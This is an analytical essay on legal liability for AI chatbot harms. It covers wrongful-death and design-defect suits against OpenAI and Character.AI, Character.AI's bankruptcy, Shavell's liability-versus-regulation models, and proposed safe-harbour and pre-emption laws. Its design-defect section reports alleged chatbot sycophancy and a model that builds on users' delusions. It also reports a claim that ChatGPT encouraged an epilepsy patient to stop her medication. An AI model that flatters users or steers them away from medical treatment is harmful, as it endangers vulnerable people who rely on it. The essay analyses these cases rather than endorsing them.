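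A ruling that chatbot output is speech would also leave some claims unaffected. A missing age check does not express an idea, and courts have always been able to punish companies for false advertising, the main claim in the state suits.

AI companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. According to National Law Review, this defense is very unlikely to succeed. A chatbot's answer is not another person's post, and plaintiffs increasingly base their claims on design features instead of content.

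### What counts as a design defect

The families who asked for coordination consider several of ChatGPT's features defective. It stored intimate details in a persistent memory, imitated human empathy, prompted users to keep talking, and was available at any hour. They also complain of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

California courts call a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps plaintiffs considerably because the company has most of the evidence.

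A feature can be good for one user and dangerous for another. Memory helps someone who returns to a long project, but it may harm someone whose delusions the model remembers and builds on. A jury that weighs the benefits to hundreds of millions of users against the harm to a few could easily find for OpenAI. It might decide differently about a product designed for children, or about a failure to add a safeguard that most users would never notice.

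Plaintiffs therefore do best when they can point to a precaution the company already uses elsewhere. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to give up her medication before she died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their argument that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit users cannot override, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. The parents conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed.

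This shows that OpenAI can set firm limits, but a firm limit on medical advice might not work as well. A copied passage is fairly easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell when explaining a drug becomes advising a patient. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a broad refusal would leave many of them worse off. A narrower rule, such as never helping a user hide a change in treatment from a doctor, would be much easier to defend as a feasible alternative.

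OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model she used. The allegations remain unproven.

### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Both companies changed their products during these years, often soon after someone sued them.

| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | Safety change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
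| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises stronger safeguards and parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls |
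| October 2025 | California adopts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| February 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates twelve cases against OpenAI | OpenAI withdraws its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT |

The timing is most striking for OpenAI's parental controls. The company announced its plans on the day the Raines sued and launched the controls about five weeks later. It had probably begun the work earlier, so the suit may have affected the timing of the controls more than the decision to build them. The attorneys general had also sent their warning the day before the announcement. The lawsuit was front-page news, so nobody can separate fear of damages from fear of bad publicity.

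Bad publicity can be enough to make a company change its product without a lawsuit. In April 2025, months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the model had become far too flattering.

Lawsuits explain Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors better than California's SB 243 does. The ban was expensive. In November 2026 about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The company called the ban "more conservative than our peers". SB 243, which the governor had signed about two weeks earlier, requires protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular break reminders for minors, but not a ban. Unlike most of its competitors, Character.AI faced a trial over a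 child's death within about a year. Still, the federal inquiry and the prospect of stricter laws could have led it to the same decision. California's SB 1119 dates from 2026, so it can help explain only later changes.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the weakest evidence that the lawsuits changed companies' behavior. OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, because it had a newer one. It restored GPT-4o within days after users who were attached to it protested. By February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it again, few people still chose it. The protests also weaken the view that the market will protect users, because customers pushed OpenAI to keep a model that plaintiffs call dangerous.

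I think the lawsuits sped up some of these changes and made at least one of them stricter. A proper test would compare companies that had been sued with similar companies that had not, as Galasso and Luo did for medical devices. That is hard here because every chatbot company could read about the same cases and expect to be sued next.

It is also unclear how many injuries the changes prevented. A ban on minors works only if the company can identify them, and the state suits accuse OpenAI of failing to check users' ages properly and building some safeguards that are easy to get around. Teenage demand also persists. A July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, cited by Fortune (2026), found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions.

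### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it sells itself or rearranges its debts. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (Abraham, 2026).

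Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology, unless someone outbid it. It had paid $5.5 million of this in September, along with a refundable $2 million deposit. It had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the chief executive, and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*.

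Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney insisted on completing the deal through bankruptcy, citing Character.AI's shrinking cash and its legal and regulatory risks. A company that takes over another usually takes on its debts and lawsuits. Disney's lawyers drafted a court order to make clear that this deal was not a merger and that Character.AI would remain responsible for all its obligations. John Newman, a law professor and former federal competition official, told reporters that decades of corporate law exist to stop buyers from taking the assets and discarding the liabilities, but that those protections were not designed for this kind of deal.

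The bankruptcy judge let the sale process go ahead over the objections of 41 states, but postponed a decision on the releases that would protect Disney and the former employees from lawsuits.

On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would buy the app and the remaining business for $24.7 million in cash, and that Disney would get its licence for $20 million. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, other considerations bring the value of Smirks and Pangs' bid to $32 million, and the company will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge still has to approve both sales. A hearing was due on 7 December, but Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general who oppose the sales asked on 3 December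 for a week's delay.

### How far the lawsuits caused it

Character.AI blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", but its accounts suggest that it would have been in serious trouble even if nobody had sued it. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries, or about $9.5 million a month. Even in its best month, its revenue was $5.3 million, about $4 million less than that average, which excludes legal fees.

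The service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа* cites a calculation that each active user brought in about 44 cents in August and cost 58 cents in computing. More users would therefore have increased the losses.

The lawsuits probably mattered more when the company looked for a rescue. It approached 28 possible partners, and the only offer it received proved unworkable. A loss-making start-up with millions of users can often find new investors, but few would want to take on investigations by 46 states and territories. Most of the losses came from the business model, but legal risk helps to explain why nobody would cover them and why Disney wanted the technology without the company.

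### What claimants can recover

The company had about $57 million in cash and investments when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai*. The two sales would bring in at most another $39 million, since Disney had already paid $5.5 million. The company would then have at most about $96 million to cover its continuing losses and the costs of the bankruptcy. Two more months of losses would leave roughly $80 million.

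Injured people normally rank behind secured lenders in a bankruptcy and share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. A hundred claimants with losses of $1 million each could not all collect in full, even if the company had no other debts. The new chief executive, Colin Adams, says he wants a settlement with the injury claimants and the states, according to TecnoAndroid's *Character.AI in bancarotta*.

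Far more money has gone to people other than the claimants. Disney expects to pay the former staff nine times what it will pay for the licence, and none of those salaries will reach the claimants. Google paid $2.7 billion two months before Garcia sued, and much of it went to the company's investors. The accident model leaves out this version of the judgment-proof problem. The company's value lay largely in its people, who could leave, so its managers and early investors had less to fear from a large judgment than the company did.

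Claimants may do better against a chatbot company's wealthy partner. Conway's ruling on Google suggests that such a partner can be liable for helping, and Google chose to settle. Disney would be harder to hold liable because it became involved after the alleged injuries, but without the releases it cannot yet be sure that nobody will sue.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with the states, which gives an idea of how much such claims can cost a rich company. Bernard and Hendrix find that many of the states' allegations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, especially about children's data and features that keep users hooked. OpenAI might owe much less, because Meta has far more users and a longer history than any chatbot company. But Meta's maximum payment is nearly 180 times the most that Character.AI could raise. The threat of paying that much can give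 OpenAI or Google a strong reason to spend more on safety, but it gives a judgment-proof start-up little additional reason to do so.

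## Liability and regulation together, and proposals to limit liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four factors: the company's ability to pay, who knows more about the risk, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

### Shavell's four factors

Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Regulation has the advantage if the company could not pay damages or would probably escape a lawsuit, because a safety rule binds it anyway. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have caused any.

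Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives examples of risks that liability can handle and risks that need regulation. Someone who cuts down a tree in their backyard knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. They can probably pay for the garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue, so liability is enough. Regulation is needed for dam collapses, which can do more damage than the dam's owner could pay for, and for cancers caused by a workplace, because the victims may never learn the cause.

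The factors lead to different conclusions for a chatbot that harms a user and for a model that helps terrorists kill thousands of people with a biological weapon.

Whether the developer or the government knows more depends on the risk. A chatbot company has records of its users' conversations and can see how a change to the model affects them, while a regulator would know little about either. If terrorists use a model to try to build a weapon, the developer knows more about the model, but governments know more about weapons and who is trying to build them, and they keep much of this secret. Shavell shows that if companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, they may take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm.

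A large developer can pay damages for one user's death, but a company like Character.AI could not pay for many deaths. No developer could pay for the harm caused by the worst attacks.

Some harms are more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. If a user dies, the family may find the user's conversation with the model on a phone or computer, and would then know whom to sue and have some evidence. Users who lose a little money to bad advice will rarely sue. After a terrorist attack, investigators might well discover which model the attackers had used, but survivors would still have to prove that the attack would probably have failed without it.

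Liability can cost less to run than regulation when there are many companies to inspect and few lawsuits. Suppose 5,000 companies offer chatbots. Inspecting each one for $20,000 would cost $100 million a year, while a hundred lawsuits at $500,000 each would cost $50 million. But if only a dozen companies train frontier models, inspecting each one for $5 million would cost $60 million, which is very little compared with the harm from an attack.

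Lawmakers can therefore rely mostly on liability for serious injuries to chatbot users, at least when the company is rich enough to pay damages. The case for regulation is much stronger for the attack, mainly because no developer could pay for the harm.

### Why using both can be better than using either

Shavell's 1983 paper also explains when a government should use both liability and regulation. In its model, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company that poses an average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

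Under liability, each company chooses its level of care *x* to minimise *x + p(x)q* min(*h, y*), where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm an accident would cause and *y* is what the company owns. Companies that could cause more harm take more care, but only until the harm exceeds what they own. All companies take too little care if victims do not always sue.

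Suppose two developers have the same choices as in the accident example: no precautions (a 5% chance of an accident), basic ones (2%, for $20 million) or thorough ones (1%, for $45 million). An accident would do $1 billion of harm at Developer A and $5 billion at Developer B. Both are strictly liable and can pay, but they end up paying for only 60% of the harm.

| Policy | Developer A takes | Developer B takes | Cost of care plus expected harm |
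|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator requires basic precautions, no liability | Basic | Basic | $160 million |
| Regulator requires thorough precautions, no liability | Thorough | Thorough | $150 million |
| Liability alone | None | Thorough | $145 million |
| Regulator requires basic precautions, with liability | Basic | Thorough | $135 million |

Under liability alone, Developer A takes no precautions because it expects to pay $30 million without them and $32 million with basic ones. The rule makes it take precautions. Developer B has more to lose in court, so it takes more precautions than the rule requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, and spare Developer A the cost of precautions it doesn't need.

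If developers had to pay for only 30% of the harm they caused, Developer B would also stop at basic precautions. The regulator should then require thorough precautions from both, and liability would add nothing.

Shavell gives a similar example, in which each person could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on precautions. If each person has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. If each has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is $86.12 again.

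A regulator can therefore require less of companies whose victims are likely to sue and collect. For mass-casualty attacks, it should set the rules almost as if nobody would sue. The model leaves out administrative costs, so using both regulation and liability also has to be worth the expense of running two systems.

### Whether tort law should have the main role

Van der Merwe and colleagues and Weil all want both liability and regulation, but they disagree about which should be primary. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role", filling the gap until there is effective regulation and supporting it afterwards. Forced to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, with other instruments filling the gaps. The disagreement depends on how much regulators know, how quickly courts can act, and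 whether liability can deal with very large harms.

Weil argues that agencies understand frontier models much less well than the companies do, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. He thinks the clearly worthwhile rules would add little, because a company that expects to pay for harm would very likely take the precautions they require anyway. That holds only if the company expects to pay for enough of the harm. Because 40% of the harm never leads to payment, Developer A skips basic precautions that are worth their cost.

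Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect companies to know more than regulators. But they doubt that judges and juries know enough either, and they warn that many of the experts who could advise a court have close ties to AI companies. Weil proposes to address this with strict liability, under which courts would not have to resolve the hardest technical questions.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most settle first, as Garcia's did, so courts rarely get the chance to clarify the law. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. His plan therefore needs a new statute, as regulation does, but a legislature could pass a liability rule once, while a regulator would have to keep updating its technical standards.

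The two sides disagree most about very large harms. Besides the judgment-proof problem, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability because they think it unfair. Weil would rely on punitive damages for near misses, which would probably need the US Supreme Court's approval, and on compulsory insurance, which few insurers may want to sell. Until those obstacles are gone, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument about catastrophes.

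Weil has the better argument about harms that companies can pay for, especially where the best precautions have yet to be invented. A regulator can require a known safety method, but it has little power to make a company look for a better one. Another advantage of liability, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, is that an industry will find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency.

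Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate the publication of model weights directly and help developers protect their models from foreign governments' hackers. He also notes that liability has little effect on developers in other countries unless those countries enforce American judgments, which would probably require a treaty.

### How safety rules and company policies become evidence

Courts often treat a company's violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

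Suppose a large developer breaks California's SB 53 by skipping a test it promised in its framework, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, none of the three state laws on frontier AI lets victims sue over a breach. The hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the breach as evidence. The developer would reply that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, not an attack on a single hospital.

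Courts usually treat a company's compliance with the rules as some evidence of care but not as a complete defence, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. A jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

Industry custom matters most where no specific rule exists. A company that ignores custom will have trouble defending itself. But custom can also protect a careless industry, because jurors may hesitate to call every company in it negligent, even though *The T.J. Hooper* allows them to.

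A victim can also cite a developer's published framework as evidence against the developer. Courts often let jurors consider whether a company followed its own safety policy, but generally do not treat the policy as the legal standard. Treating it as the standard would give companies another reason to promise less.

Companies may also avoid investigating risks for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, count this work as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for some risks. SB 53 partly adopts the first option by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Strict liability would make the records less damaging to companies because victims would not have to show what the company knew, though the records might still help victims prove causation.

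### Illinois's SB 3444

Some legislators would instead protect developers from lawsuits. The broadest proposal is Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, but critics considered it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer's model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did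 it.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and at release publish a report on its safety tests. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

These conditions would not be hard to meet. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer would not need a new protocol or report for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Because the duty to follow the protocol seems to end at release, a developer that carelessly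 ignored later signs of misuse might keep its protection.

Oddly, the threshold would also mean that if a developer's carelessness helped terrorists kill or seriously injure 99 people, the victims could sue as usual, but if there were 100 victims, none of them could recover anything from a developer that met the conditions. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill makes developers liable regardless of fault once a disaster causes 100 deaths.

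SB 3444 did not leave committee in the spring session. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists four successive committee deadlines, the last on 22 May 2026. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee that day, and no later action is recorded. Illinois adopted its audit law about six weeks after that.

### The RISE Act and audits under SB 813

In June 2025, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act, which would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. A developer would have to publish up-to-date information about how its model works and where it tends to fail. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

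The bill would make the professional responsible for checking the AI's work. This is sensible when the professional can do so easily, as when a lawyer looks up a case that the AI has cited. It is less sensible when the developer could fix the problem for less than the checking would cost. For example, if a model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, the developer could keep its protection by warning doctors about the flaw instead of fixing it. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, but the developer would have less reason to fix the model.

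California's SB 813 does much less to limit liability, because the jury decides how much weight to give a voluntary audit as evidence. The victim can argue that the auditor missed something important or that the company ignored the auditor's advice. The audit would do little to help the company under strict liability, since the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

| Measure | Harm covered | What the company must do | Effect on a lawsuit |
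|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 3444 (not passed) | Catastrophes | Publish and follow its own protocol, and publish a report | No liability unless intentional or reckless |
| RISE Act (not passed) | Errors when professionals use AI | Publish information about the model and its failures | No liability unless reckless or fraudulent |
| California's SB 813 (law) | Any harm where the audit is relevant | Have a voluntary audit | The audit can count as evidence |

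Congress may also limit auditors' liability. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan followed their Great American AI Act draft with a narrower bill on frontier AI, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). It would make federally licensed auditors immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury, and victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

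Without some protection from liability, few auditors would accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But under this bill, an auditor that carelessly missed a danger would face little penalty beyond losing its licence. The auditor's immunity would not extend to the developer, so victims could still sue the company best able to prevent the harm.

### The case for and against a safe harbour

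A safe harbour makes the law more predictable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts' mistakes make the outcome of lawsuits uncertain for companies, which discourages useful activities. In their theory, a regulator can help by setting safety standards in advance, and companies that comply should sometimes face smaller penalties or no liability. Predictability matters most to a small developer that does not know what a jury will consider reasonable and could not survive losing a lawsuit.

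A safe harbour can also reward companies for precautions they would otherwise skip. The strictly liable developer that pays for only one harm in four takes no precautions, because basic ones would raise its expected costs from $25 million to $30 million. If basic precautions protected it from liability, it would take them, because its total cost would then be only $20 million.

But a safe harbour removes the reason to do more than the rule requires. In the example with two developers, a rule requiring basic precautions worked well because the threat of lawsuits made Developer B take thorough ones. If the rule also protected companies that complied from lawsuits, Developer B would stop at basic precautions and the total cost would rise from $135 million to $160 million. That total is worse than with no liability and a rule requiring thorough precautions from both.

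The damage from protecting developers from liability could grow as safety methods improve, because a protected developer can ignore a cheap new method until the regulator changes the rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that even conditional protection could "ossify" safety practice in a field where safety is still poorly understood.

A safe harbour is therefore easiest to justify when the required precautions are demanding, a regulator keeps them up to date, and someone outside the company checks them. SB 3444 met none of these conditions, because each developer would have written its own standard and nobody would have had to verify that it was adequate. A legislature could also offer less than full immunity, for example by protecting compliant companies only from punitive damages, or by letting compliance count as evidence, as in SB 813. Either option would give a careful company some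 credit while still letting a jury consider whether it should have done more.

### Whether federal law would displace state lawsuits

Federal pre-emption of state law could also limit liability, because nearly all the lawsuits against AI developers rest on state law. Without a federal statute, President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

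Neither step cancels a state law or stops anyone from suing, and Congress has not passed a general law that overrides state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The bills now under discussion would mainly displace state regulation. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it would probably have survived. A state law imposing strict liability only on frontier developers would have been more likely to be overridden, because a developer could argue that the law specifically regulated development.

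The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, as well as laws protecting children. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause is aimed at.

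The pre-emption clause does not mention tort claims, so whether it bars them is open to some dispute. It covers any state law "or other requirement", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that a similar word in a medical device law included duties that state courts enforce by awarding damages. A developer might therefore argue that a lawsuit over its failure to warn the public about a catastrophic risk would impose a state disclosure requirement. The victim could answer that negligence law is generally applicable. This is the better reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly preserving tort claims.

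State liability laws aimed at AI could not rely on the exception for generally applicable laws, but most should survive because they do not concern disclosure, audits or incident reporting. California's AB 316, for example, only stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

Trahan has since proposed to weaken the pre-emption further. On 19 November 2026 she released a revised summary under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not yet been published.

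Other drafts leave the position of tort claims less clear:

- Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These are much the same areas as in the FRONTIER Act.
- A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. A federal duty could either add to state negligence law or replace it, depending on the wording.
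- Senator Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules, but Barnes & Thornburg note that many might survive under its general exception.

Technology companies' main argument for pre-emption is that they need one set of rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state requirements would be especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that even a three-year ban would stop states from responding to new dangers, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's argument is a stronger reason to pre-empt state regulation than state tort law, since companies in other industries have long sold the same product under fifty versions of negligence law.

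Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to override a veto without many Republican votes.
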